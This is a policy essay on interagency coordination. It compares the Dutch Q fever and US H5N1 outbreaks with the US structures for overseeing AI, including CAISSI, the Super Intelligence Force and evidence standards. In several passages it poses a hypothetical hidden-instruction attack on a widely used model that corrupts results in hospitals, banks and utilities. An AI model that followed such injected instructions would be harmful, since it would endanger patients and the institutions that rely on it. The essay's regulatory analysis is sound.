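The first warning signs appeared in animals. In 2005 the Animal Health Service, a private company that tests samples for farmers, linked miscarriages on large goat farms to the Q fever bacterium. In 2006 it found six more infected farms and reported that relatives of one goat farmer had fallen seriously ill after a visit. Both the agriculture ministry and the national public health institute had access to this information. Three research institutes asked the agriculture ministry to pay for better tests and a survey of infected animals, but it declined. According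 to one institute's notes, Q fever was "less relevant" to the ministry's animal health department because it was not a notifiable animal disease, meaning one that farmers must report.

In May 2007 a hospital and a family doctor near the village of Herpen, in the Dutch province of Noord-Brabant, noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia. By 17 July the authorities knew of 49 Q fever patients. On 23 July a team of outbreak experts asked the agriculture ministry for data on infected farms and proposed systematically monitoring all farms with a Q fever problem. Senior officials from the agriculture and health ministries considered the advice the same day. The agriculture ministry promised to pass on what it could, but pointed out that the Animal Health Service was a private company. The officials put off the monitoring. Farmers had to report a disease if it harmed animals or trade, and considering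 harm to people would have brought "a new element" into the system.

On 3 October the experts asked the government to make reporting mandatory before the 2008 lambing season, when they expected exposure to rise again. The agriculture ministry promised a proposal within five days. Three weeks later it wrote that it had too little information to decide. The health ministry complained in January about the slow progress. Mandatory reporting began on 12 June 2008, more than eight months after the experts had asked for it.

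The people tracing the outbreak needed to know exactly where the infected farms were. In July 2007 the regional health service received a map that showed only the first two digits of each farm's postcode. Under a "gentlemen's agreement", officials could add details by telephone, but these narrowed the location only to a zone five to ten kilometres wide. Farmers had sent in their samples in confidence and were afraid of being shunned. The Evaluatiecommissie Q-koorts accepts that this fear was justified, but points out that a farmer can report a disease to the authorities without the public learning the farm's name. It also considers that privacy mattered less once many hundreds of people were ill.

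The health and agriculture ministries disagreed about what evidence justified action. The health ministry knew that goats and sheep were the usual source of human outbreaks and that patients were clustering around farms where many goats had miscarried, and it considered this enough to justify first measures. The agriculture ministry wanted scientific proof that the goats were causing the human cases, because it expected farmers to challenge its orders in court. As late as 12 May 2009, one of its representatives said that the government had already taken many measures without a causal link, and opposed taking more without better grounds.

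The agriculture ministry had some reason for caution. Experts believed that the bacterium was present in animals all over the country, usually without making people ill, and outbreaks abroad had rarely returned the next year. But the bacterium's long-standing presence could not explain why the number of patients kept growing. The ministry changed its mind in 2009 because of two findings. People living within two kilometres of an infected farm were 31 times as likely to be infected as people five kilometres away, and milk tests showed that most goat farms were free of the bacterium.

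Both findings depended on knowing which farms were infected. German researchers had already found the same effect of distance around a flock of sheep in Jena in 2005. A laboratory test for the milk of individual goats existed when the Dutch epidemic began, but the committee thinks the authorities took too long to adapt it for whole farms. The agriculture ministry was therefore demanding proof that the health ministry could not produce without farm data.

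The delay also left the government with harsher options. Vaccination does little for a goat that is already pregnant, and in 2008 the vaccine arrived after many goats had mated. By December 2009, 55 farms were infected and nobody could say whether vaccination would protect people the following spring. The government then ordered the slaughter of all pregnant goats and sheep on infected farms, whether or not each animal was infected. The cull killed 62,500 animals. The Evaluatiecommissie Q-koorts believes that a breeding ban before the 2009 mating season, combined with vaccination, could have made the cull unnecessary. It could not work out the effect of any single measure, so it does not claim that faster action would have reduced the number of patients.

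### H5N1 in American dairy cattle

On 25 March 2024 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that dairy cows in Texas and Kansas had H5N1 bird flu. Later genetic studies suggested the virus had passed from wild birds to cattle around the end of 2023, so it had probably been spreading for months. The Congressional Research Service's *Avian Influenza (Bird Flu) in the United States* (2025) counts more than 1,070 infected herds in 17 states by 21 May 2025. It also lists 70 human cases, 41 of them in people exposed to dairy herds and 24 in people exposed to poultry, and one person died. The virus does not spread easily between people, but flu viruses can mutate and exchange genes, and more than half of the people with reported H5N1 infections worldwide before 2019 died.

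Different agencies had authority over the cows, the milk and the workers. USDA could restrict the movement of cattle between states, and state agriculture departments could quarantine farms. The FDA shared responsibility for milk safety with the states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated human infections, but it had no general right to enter farms or test workers and normally needed an invitation from the state. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration oversaw workplace safety, but Congress has long barred it from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees.

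USDA also controlled most of the genetic data from cattle. Scientists use these data to work out when a virus entered a herd, how it is spreading and whether it is adapting to mammals. USDA published a large set of sequences on 21 April, almost four weeks after its announcement. The files left out each sample's state and collection date, so outside researchers could see that the virus was changing but had trouble tracing where it had been.

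Testing milk gave a quicker picture. By late April nine states had reported infected herds. The FDA tested milk from shops and found fragments of the virus in about one sample in five. Researchers at Ohio State University and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital also found viral genetic material in retail milk from states with no reported outbreak. Pasteurisation had killed the virus, so the milk was not dangerous to drink. But the fragments had to come from infected cows, and farmers or officials had evidently missed some of them.

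A federal order that took effect on 29 April required farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state. Herds that stayed in their state could still go untested. Colorado ordered weekly tests of the milk tanks on its dairy farms in July, but USDA did not order national milk testing until December.

In January 2025 the new administration told federal health agencies to pause most external communication, and the CDC's weekly journal missed an issue for the first time in its history. The pause reportedly held back a survey of 150 vets who worked with cattle, which was published in mid-February. Three of the vets had antibodies to the virus, and one of them had worked only in states with no known infections in dairy cows. State officials could have used that finding to decide where to test. The delay came from the administration's order, not from the two agencies' divided authority.

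### Which failures came from overlap

One way to tell whether overlap caused a failure is to imagine a single agency with all the powers that the Dutch ministries or the American agencies held between them. If the failure would probably have happened anyway, overlap did not cause it.

If one minister had been responsible for both health and agriculture during the Dutch dispute about proof, that minister would still have had to weigh the goat farmers against the patients, but could not have spent two years waiting for another ministry to give way. The minutes of a regional meeting in October 2008 record an unnamed participant saying that the health ministry was in charge but lacked the tools, while the agriculture ministry had the measures. The Evaluatiecommissie Q-koorts reached much the same view and recommended that the health minister have the final say in a zoonotic crisis. Its recommendation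 influenced the Dutch Zoonoses Structure set up afterwards.

A merger would not have prevented every dispute, because similar ones broke out inside the agriculture ministry. In March 2008 the ministry's director-general told its food safety authority that it had failed to take the lead on collecting farm data. The authority replied that it was not responsible for the data as long as reporting was voluntary.

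A lack of legal powers caused part of the Dutch delay, but less of it than officials thought at the time. Inspectors who visited farms in 2008 could not punish anyone for ignoring hygiene advice. But when the ministries checked a draft of the evaluation, they realised that the animal health act had allowed them to make Q fever notifiable all along. The committee also learned from another report that the agriculture ministry could have required the Animal Health Service to identify the farms behind its anonymous results. The ministry had not used the powers it had, and a new law would not necessarily have changed that. The vaccine shortage was a separate problem that no reorganisation could have solved.

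In the United States, the CDC's authority had gaps that even full agreement with USDA would not have closed. CDC staff had no right to enter a farm and test the workers. Federalism added to the difficulty, because Colorado could require weekly tests while other states left testing to the farmer. Merging the federal agencies would not have changed the states' powers.

The influence of industry is harder to judge. Kahn argues that agriculture departments typically protect farming in the early stages of an epidemic because that is part of their mandate, citing BSE in Britain and bird flu in Asia as other examples. In December 2009, Dutch doctors said on television that economic interests had come before public health, a claim both ministers denied. Farming organisations appointed the board of the foundation that owned the Animal Health Service, which gave them a formal position in the system.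 Yet the committee found that the government had hardly involved the goat farmers. The government had worried about how they would react but had asked little of them, so they may have influenced policy without having to lobby.

In the United States, farmers had reason to avoid tests that could restrict the movement of their cattle. Many dairy workers were immigrants who could not afford to miss work or did not want contact with the authorities. These incentives would exist however federal responsibilities were divided, although an agency that also promotes dairy products may be less willing to confront them.

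### Overlap as insurance

Some overlap is worth keeping. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding spares, so that one broken part does not bring down an aircraft. Government reformers often do the opposite and remove every duplicate in the name of efficiency. An organisation left with a single channel for each task fails whenever that channel fails. Landau saw the US Constitution, with its two chambers and separate branches, as deliberately redundant.

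If two agencies each miss a real danger with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Two agencies that each miss one danger in five will together miss one in 25. The same reasoning applies to capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, because the industry would have to capture both agencies to be safe from action.

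However, this holds only if either agency can act alone. The table below uses invented figures, in which each agency misses 20% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases.

| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | Harmless cases acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two agencies can act | 4% | 19% |
| Both agencies must agree | 36% | 1% |

When both agencies must agree, a mistake by either one is enough to block action, so the system misses a real danger with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. That makes it less likely to respond to the danger than one agency would be on its own. But requiring agreement prevents nearly all false alarms, which is a good reason to require it before a drastic step like a mass cull.

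Overlapping mandates helped the Dutch authorities detect Q fever in goats. In 2004 the food safety authority, which was under the agriculture ministry, suggested that a planned study of another infection in goats also look for the Q fever bacterium, because it could make people seriously ill. The public health institute was less worried at the time and did not have Q fever on its list of the most threatening diseases. The food safety authority's suggestion led to the study that found the infected goat farms. The Evaluatiecommissie Q-koorts could not tell whether the two agencies ever discussed their different views.

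The regional health service also provided a second opinion. It kept pressing for action on goat manure, and others accused it of meddling in veterinary matters. The committee defended the service because the government's own experts were saying that manure might spread the disease. In July 2009 the service and the province both wrote to ministers asking for stronger measures. The province's governor also persuaded the two ministers to visit the area, although the province had no formal role in disease control.

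The health ministry could chair meetings and warn doctors, but only the agriculture ministry could order measures affecting goats on farms. Several bodies could raise the alarm, but in practice both ministries had to agree before anyone could act on farms. Landau's argument therefore holds in the Dutch case only for raising the alarm, the part of the system that was redundant.

The H5N1 outbreak supports his argument more clearly. The FDA and university researchers could buy milk in a shop without asking a farmer or USDA for permission. This got around both USDA's limited testing and the farmers' reluctance, and the results did not depend on either of them reporting honestly. But testing the milk could show only that there were infected cows somewhere in the supply. Tracing the herd and protecting its workers still required someone with access to the farm. The survey of vets was another independent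 check, and the communications pause shows how easily a government can stop such checks if all the checkers answer to the same administration.

### Agencies that promote AI and police it

Several AI authorities have a double role, as agriculture ministries do. The US Commerce Department tests AI models and controls their export, but it also promotes American technology abroad. The European AI Office enforces the rules and also supports AI development in Europe. The NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models, and the agency also uses frontier models. An agency that relies on a model may not want its release delayed, or may want to keep the model to itself.

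The Q fever record is a reason to expect agencies that both promote and regulate an industry to act late. The Commerce Department has not fit that pattern so far. In June it imposed drastic export controls on Anthropic's models, apparently on little evidence. One explanation is that promoting AI also means keeping it from rivals, which can favour quick restrictions. The double role may therefore lead an agency to act too late or too quickly, and one episode is not enough to tell which is more common.

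One remedy is to separate the two jobs. The United States did this with nuclear power in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to a new body. After BSE, Britain moved food safety from its agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency. Separation removes a conflict of interest inside one agency, but the two resulting agencies may then disagree, as the Dutch ministries did. It works best if the new regulator is both responsible for safety and able to issue orders. A regulator that could only advise the Commerce Department would be in much the same position as the Dutch health ministry.

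### Conflicting standards of evidence

Security, financial and health regulators also differ on what counts as proof, often for good reasons. Suppose government testers discover a hidden-instruction attack, like the one in the earlier example, that works on a widely used model. A security agency might consider one working attack enough, since an enemy needs only one. A bank supervisor would want to know whether the bank's own checks would catch a manipulated loan application. The FDA would ask whether the attack could change the reading of a brain scan and how often, because patients could die if software that detects strokes were withdrawn.

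If the testers' results are classified, the FDA may be unable to check them. It would then be asking for proof of harm while the security agency held the best evidence of how the harm could happen. The FDA may also be unable to pass on complaints about faulty scans if they contain patients' records or a manufacturer's trade secrets. This resembles the Dutch deadlock, except that here each side might be withholding something the other needs.

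The agencies could agree in advance how much evidence each kind of action requires, and ask for less when the action is small and easy to undo, instead of applying one standard of proof to everything. The Dutch agriculture ministry had a sound case for demanding strong evidence before it ordered a cull, but a much weaker case for demanding it before telling the health service where the infected farms were. Because the ministry hesitated over small steps, it had to order the cull while the evidence on vaccination was still uncertain.

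One credible demonstration of the hidden-instruction attack could be enough to alert the other regulators and require the developer to investigate. If a second team reproduced the attack, that could justify a short suspension of the affected feature. A longer withdrawal from hospitals would require evidence about patients, including those who would be worse off without the software. Some of these measures would require powers that US agencies do not currently have.

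Such a scheme is easier to apply to AI in one respect, because testers with access to a model can repeat an attack within hours, whereas the Dutch had to wait until the next lambing season to see whether a measure had worked. A temporary restriction on a closed model is easier to justify on early evidence than a cull because the developer can restore the service later, although even a short shutdown disrupts customers, as the one in June did. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it makes sense to demand the stronger evidence of safety before release.

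Redundancy is also most useful in testing. Several agencies could examine the same frontier model and freely report what they found, while the most disruptive orders would still need agreement. But this redundancy would help only if the agencies' mistakes were independent. If they all received the same version of a model from the developer and ran the same classified tests, they would probably all miss the same flaw, and three approvals would provide little more evidence than one. The FDA's milk survey was valuable because the agency got its samples from shops. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a health or energy regulator that uses its own staff and examples to test the product its hospitals or utilities use, without waiting for results from the developer or the NSA.

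## Who convenes the agencies, and with what power

The Dutch health and agriculture ministries met throughout the Q fever epidemic, but nobody at those meetings could settle a dispute between them. A government that wants several agencies to act together on AI has to decide who convenes them and who settles their disagreements. It can create a dedicated regulator, name a lead agency, set up a joint committee of equals, or place a secretariat above the ministries.

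### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | Who can be overruled | What the law must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated regulator | The regulator, within its own field | Companies, and other agencies only where the statute says so | A statute with powers over developers |
| Lead agency | The lead on the common plan, each agency on its own orders | Other agencies on the plan, but rarely on the use of their own powers | A designation, often by executive order |
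| Joint committee of equals | The members together | Nobody | An agreement among the members |
| Secretariat above the ministries | The head of government, on the secretariat's advice | Ministries, where the law leaves them a choice | An executive order to set it up, and usually a statute if it is to control budgets |

Suppose again that an update leaves a general-purpose model open to hidden instructions, and hospitals, banks and a utility all notice strange results. A dedicated regulator could order the developer to repair the model for every customer. The FDA would still have to decide whether doctors could keep using the scan software in the meantime, because that regulator would know little about strokes.

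If CISA were the lead agency, it would collect the reports and draw up a common plan. The FDA and the bank supervisors would probably follow the plan if they agreed with it, but CISA could not use their powers for them. A joint committee might notice sooner that three sectors had the same fault, because its members would already be comparing reports. Its next step would depend on its most reluctant member. A White House secretariat could press that member, and the president could dismiss a department head who refused to act. But the secretariat would have no more legal power over the developer than the departments already have together.

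When every member must agree, a larger committee is more likely to miss a real danger. The chance was 36% for the two agencies in the earlier example, and with the same error rate it rises to 49% for three members and 67% for five. These figures assume that members judge independently. Officials who talk to each other do not, so a real committee should do better, but each added member is still another person who can say no.

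Governments often mix the designs. Executive Order 14409 treats the Treasury, the NSA and CISA much like a committee of equals, but lets the NSA director set the threshold for covered models.

### Legal tools for sharing authority

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, is the standard American account of the problem. Shared regulatory space is their term for a field in which Congress has given several agencies overlapping or closely related powers, so that none of them can succeed alone. They doubt that merging agencies is usually the answer. Congress seldom does it, and the agencies often have different expertise that a merger could weaken. They concentrate instead on consultation duties, agreements between agencies, joint rules and central review by the White House, which make separate agencies take account of each other.

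Under the weakest kind of consultation duty, one agency must ask another for its opinion but may ignore it. American law on hydroelectric dams has two stronger kinds. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a dam, fish and wildlife agencies recommend ways to protect the fish, and the commission must publish its reasons if it rejects their advice. If the dam is in a national forest, the department that manages the forest can set conditions that the commission must accept.

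Executive Order 14409 uses the weak version, since the NSA director can disregard the officials he consults without explaining why. A duty to give reasons would suit this case well. If HHS asked the NSA to treat a model as covered because it threatened hospitals, the NSA would have to explain any refusal. Because the tests are classified, it might have to give that explanation to HHS officials with security clearances instead of the public.

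Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about who does what. In 2019 the FDA and USDA agreed on how to oversee meat grown from animal cells. The FDA supervises the cells while they grow, and USDA takes over when the producer harvests them. Similar agreements could settle which agency contacts an AI developer when a hospital reports a fault and how soon the other agencies hear about it. These agreements are quick to arrange because they need no new law. But courts rarely enforce them, and an agency that loses interest can usually withdraw.

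A joint rule binds companies as well as the agencies that write it. Freeman and Rossi's best-known example is the 2010 standard for cars, in which the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency combined their requirements on greenhouse gases and fuel economy. Manufacturers could then design one fleet to satisfy both.

Joint rules can take more than a decade. In 2010 Congress told federal financial regulators to write quality standards for software that estimates home values for mortgage lenders, and six agencies issued the final rule in 2024. The delay may be due more to the agencies' other work after the financial crisis than to any disagreement, but a similar delay would be a problem for AI rules because developers release several models a year.

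The fourth tool is central review. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, examines important draft rules and circulates them to other agencies for comment. Independent regulators such as the FTC were largely outside this system until February 2025, when President Trump ordered them to submit their rules too. Central review can catch two rules that contradict each other. It is much less useful when an agency fails to act or when the government applies informal pressure, such as its request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

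### What happens when one sector leads

One Health programmes have tried most of these arrangements, but researchers have seldom compared them. In *Constructing a One Health governance architecture*, Faijue, Osorio Segui and colleagues (2024) screened 1,277 publications from 2000 to 2023 and found only nine that met their criteria. Some of those are only loosely about One Health, such as one on managing high blood pressure in China and another on community health programmes in Liberia. The review's main findings are general endorsements of collaboration and stakeholder engagement, and none shows that one design works better than another. The case for any design therefore rests mainly on individual countries' experience.

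In *Strengthening governance for antimicrobial resistance*, Clifford Astbury, Singh and colleagues (2025) draw on experience that includes their own work advising governments on drug-resistant infections. They report that countries that put one sector in charge most often choose human health. They attribute this partly to the World Health Organization, which has done much to set the agenda on drug resistance and has close contacts in health ministries. The other sectors may then lose interest because they no longer feel the programme is theirs, and the lead sector may favour its own priorities.

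Security and finance have the position in American AI policy that human health has in One Health. If the health ministries' experience is a guide, hospitals and utilities will gradually stop contributing to a process in which others set the priorities. The lead agencies would then lose useful information, because hospitals and utilities are the sectors most likely to notice that a model works badly with old equipment.

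An agency can be formally named as leader and still lead poorly. HHS is the federal lead for public health, but in January 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership and coordination of health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes. Three years later, 83 of GAO's recommendations on preparing for and responding to these emergencies were still open, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026).

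A lead agency can have more authority over the others during a crisis than in ordinary times. The Dutch committee's proposal to give the health minister the final say, for example, covered only zoonotic crises. An AI equivalent would let one agency overrule the sector regulators only for a short period after a model met agreed criteria for danger. In the United States this would probably need a statute, because the FDA and the bank supervisors get their powers from Congress and an executive order cannot transfer those powers to another agency.

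### Committees and joint offices

Kenya tried to give its human health and animal health ministries equal standing. In 2011 it set up a Zoonotic Disease Unit, described in *Establishing a One Health office in Kenya* (Mbabu et al., 2014), and each ministry sent a senior epidemiologist. The two worked together every day, so neither ministry had to wait for a formal meeting to learn what the other knew.

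In 2015 officials and experts from both sides ranked 36 zoonotic diseases and agreed on five priorities, headed by anthrax. A shared list is a modest achievement, but it prevents the ministries from preparing for different emergencies. However, the unit could not order either ministry to act on the list. Kenya also transferred most health and veterinary services to 47 county governments from 2013, so a national office depended on local officials for much of the practical work. Clifford Astbury and colleagues find that this difficulty is common in decentralised countries. Without a joint local body, staff must send information to the capital before anyone can combine it, which slows the response.

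The United States has a much larger arrangement, the U.S. One Health Coordination Unit, which dates from January 2024. The CDC, the USDA and the Interior Department, which is responsible for wildlife, lead it jointly. Its members come from 27 federal agencies, and it has further networks for state and local officials and for outside organisations. As a committee of equals, it can reach nearly everybody who matters but has no power to direct them.

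The unit planned a working group on how federal agencies should watch for new diseases together. GAO reports that the unit has paused this work, partly to concentrate on New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Screwworm is a serious threat to cattle and a reasonable priority, but the pause delays work meant to help agencies notice the next threat. An AI committee would face the same temptation to put off work on detecting new risks each time a developer announced a powerful model.

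Another American body, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center in the Department of Homeland Security, shows that a legal mandate does not guarantee authority over other agencies. Congress gave the center a duty to improve the government's ability to identify and track biological events. It runs a system through which agencies share information and has an advisory board of senior officials. But it cannot direct its partners' activities or spending, so its work depends on how much they choose to help.

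Britain's equivalent for technology is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which began in 2020 with the competition, data protection and communications regulators. The financial regulator joined as a full member in 2021. The forum has a chief executive and a small staff, but its members take part voluntarily and keep all their own powers.

Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser gave the competition and data protection regulators a good reason to cooperate. These cookies are small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Removing them promised more privacy but could also have given Google an advantage over rival advertising companies. If each regulator had considered only its own concern, the data protection regulator might have approved the plan and the competition regulator might have blocked it. They published a joint statement in 2021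 on how their aims fitted together. In 2022 the competition regulator accepted binding promises from Google, after working with the data protection regulator on privacy. Google later dropped the plan, so nobody knows how well the compromise would have worked.

In *Digital regulation*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2021) welcomed the forum's cooperation but thought a voluntary body was too weak to deal with real conflicts. It wanted Parliament to give the forum a legal basis, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts by directing its members. The forum, a committee of equals, would have become more like a secretariat with authority over regulators. The government did not adopt the proposal.

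In 2024 the forum opened a trial advice service for companies whose AI or digital products raised questions for at least two of its members. A company could submit one question and get a single informal reply from all the regulators concerned. The service helps companies that want to follow the rules, but it is less useful against those that don't. Neither the medicines regulator nor the energy regulator is a full member, so a stroke-scanning tool would still fall partly outside the forum.

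Both the British forum and the Kenyan unit were small, and that probably helped them. A body with 27 member agencies leaves out fewer perspectives but has more people to consult. Nigeria addressed this problem when writing its second national plan on drug resistance by consulting widely among sectors and regions at the start, then leaving a smaller technical group to steer the drafting. Singapore set up an office whose staff only coordinate the agencies working on drug resistance. Clifford Astbury and colleagues cite this as an important reason the country was able to carry out its plan.

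Such bodies can also work for one kind of problem and fail for another. Coordination built for outbreaks does not always extend to drug resistance, because resistance rarely produces a sudden event that brings everyone together. AI poses both kinds of problem. Mythos alarmed ministers and bankers within hours, but a model that slightly misjudges thousands of loan applications might never cause an emergency, so a committee that meets only after an alarm might never discuss those loans.

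### Proposals for a single AI regulator

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and require approval for the most dangerous before anyone could sell them. Congress began to consider the idea seriously after ChatGPT appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to run such a licensing system. In 2025 the same senators introduced a bill that would put a testing program for advanced models in the Department of Energy, which already employs scientists accustomed to classified work.

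The best argument for a dedicated regulator is that it could deal with the developer directly. It could employ enough specialists to understand frontier models, whereas a dozen sector regulators would compete to hire the same few people. It would also be clear which agency should handle a fault in the model. The European AI Office already has something like this role for general-purpose models.

A new regulator would still have to share authority with existing agencies. It might know that a model had a flaw, but the FDA would still judge the danger to a stroke patient. The two could disagree about whether to suspend the model, although one of them would at least have power over the developer. Congress would need to specify in advance whose decision prevails, or the new agency would only add another participant to the discussions.

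Merging existing offices would create further problems. Congress combined 22 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, and GAO put the merger on its high-risk list in 2003. Parts of the department's management were still on the list more than twenty years later. An AI regulator would need to absorb far fewer people, so this example counts more against moving the AI staff of the FDA or the bank supervisors into a new department than against creating a small agency alongside the existing ones.

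The choice between a department and a commission also affects how easily the president can remove a regulator's leaders. The president could dismiss the cabinet secretary in charge of a Department of Artificial Intelligence at any time. Congress traditionally gave members of independent commissions fixed terms to insulate them from politics. But President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025, so a fixed term may protect a regulator less than its designers expect.

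### Close to the head of government

The 18 experts whom GAO brought together in the spring of 2025 complained that nobody had the authority to direct American monitoring of new diseases across agencies. Each existing coordination group looked after its own agency's interests and could not make other agencies share what they knew. Much of the cooperation between agencies depended on officials who happened to know each other.

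Experts in the group suggested a leadership body drawn from several sectors. They disagreed more about the risks of each possible location for it than about its purpose. A body in the White House would be more likely to have authority over agencies and their funding, but an administration with other priorities could ignore it. A body in a department would have some protection from political change but less authority. GAO did not count how many of the experts supported the idea and does not endorse it. The Center for Strategic & International Studies and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense have also recommended a central authority.

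American pandemic policy supports the warning about the White House. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration set up a global health security team in the National Security Council. The first Trump administration dissolved it in 2018 and moved its work to other teams, and the Biden administration restored it in 2021. Congress then tried to make the function permanent by creating a White House pandemic office in a 2022 statute. The statute required the office to exist but could not force a president to use it, and the second Trump administration left it almost without staff.

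Senegal put its One Health platform in the prime minister's office, and other governments have made similar choices. A prime minister can order two ministries to settle a dispute but may not have time to learn the details. Clifford Astbury and colleagues therefore expect high-level leadership to work best where the disease is already a political priority.

Thailand coordinates its work on drug resistance through a senior chair and permanent officials. The prime minister appoints the national committee, and a deputy prime minister chairs it. The livestock department has a formal role in leading the committee and setting priorities, so the health ministry cannot treat it as subordinate. Officials from the different sectors coordinate the daily work themselves and can continue if the government changes or the deputy prime minister loses interest.

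On 4 October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new US coordinating body for AI. It is called the "Super Intelligence Force", after the president's preferred name for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

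Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. None of the members named in these reports comes from the health or energy department. It may therefore consult hospitals and utilities as outside groups, while the intelligence and defence agencies are represented among its members.

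The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that when the president announced the force, he did not say what powers it would have. It can probably do whatever the president will order and existing law allows a department to do. It could tell CISA and HHS to agree on a plan for hospitals, but it could tell Anthropic to repair a model only if one of its members already had a legal basis for doing so.

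Ferguson's membership may give the force some indirect power, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. It also puts him in an awkward position, because the commission he chairs is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, while the force's first stated purpose is American leadership in their industry. An investigation that found serious safety failures could help the public but embarrass the force.

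Congress created Clayton's post, director of national intelligence, in 2004 because intelligence agencies had failed to combine what they knew before the 2001 attacks. Most of those agencies belong to other departments, so Congress gave the director a large say over their joint budget. Clayton has no such say over what the FDA or the Energy Department spends on AI. He also already has a full-time job, so the shortage of attention that One Health researchers describe is a serious risk.

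### The AI testing centre and its independence

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then.

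Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

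ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House connection was informal and that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to an office there. The accounts describe the same direction of change but leave its legal form unclear.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving the work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told the Associated Press that a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The White House did not answer specific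 questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI models perform. Members of Congress began asking about this in August, two months before news of the planned move, so the move itself cannot explain it. White House influence might explain it if Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage the centre by then, but so might the loss of two directors and other staff. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

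These events complicate the simple choice between authority and independence. GAO's experts thought a department might protect a coordinating body from politics, but CAISSI lost a director within days while it was inside the Commerce Department. It is also unclear how much authority CAISSI would gain. Its staff would be closer to two of the advisers the NSA director consults about covered models, but no closer to the director, who makes the decision.

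Backing from the top of government seems to have helped Britain's AI Security Institute get started. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding and a chair who reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Later that year it became an institute within the technology department. Being in an ordinary department has not prevented it from working. It has kept a far larger budget than CAISSI's and continues to publish test results, including those on Mythos.

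Europe dealt with a related problem after BSE, when the public no longer trusted governments to be honest about beef. The European Union founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks and publish its scientific opinions. The European Commission and the member states decide what to do about the risks. They can reject the authority's advice, but only after it has been published.

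AI oversight could divide the work in the same way. A convener needs the president's support because it has to persuade departments to do things they would rather not. A testing centre must be able to report that a popular American model is dangerous, even when the president is celebrating it. If the same officials do both jobs, an unwelcome test result becomes a problem for their own policy.

A statute could protect CAISSI wherever it is housed. It could give the director a fixed term, fund the centre separately from the departments that promote AI, and require it to publish its results by a deadline. Some results would have to stay secret, since a full account of how a model breaks into hospital networks would help attackers. The centre could still publish which model it had tested, how serious the danger was, and whether a second team had confirmed the result. It could send the details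 to staff with security clearance at the health and energy regulators.

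## How a warning becomes a joint decision

A coordinating body can act only on the warnings that reach it. *Escalation* means passing a warning to a higher decision-making level under agreed criteria. The Dutch government created a new escalation procedure after the Q fever epidemic, and its first ten years show where such a procedure speeds up decisions and where it doesn't. The US government has published no comparable procedure for AI warnings that concern several sectors, although in late 2026 it received a warning that concerned nearly every sector.

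### The Dutch Zoonoses Structure

The Dutch health and agriculture ministries established the Zoonoses Structure in 2011. *Signalling and responding to zoonotic threats using a One Health approach* (van der Giessen, Vlaanderen and colleagues, 2022) covers the structure's first decade.

The procedure starts with a monthly signalling forum of 18 experts in human medicine, veterinary medicine, insects and wildlife. Their institutes appoint them and name substitutes. One of the institutes is Royal GD, the private Animal Health Service from the Q fever epidemic. Members report anything unusual, such as a cluster of dead hares, and assess it together in confidence. If a threat looks urgent, they don't wait for the next meeting.

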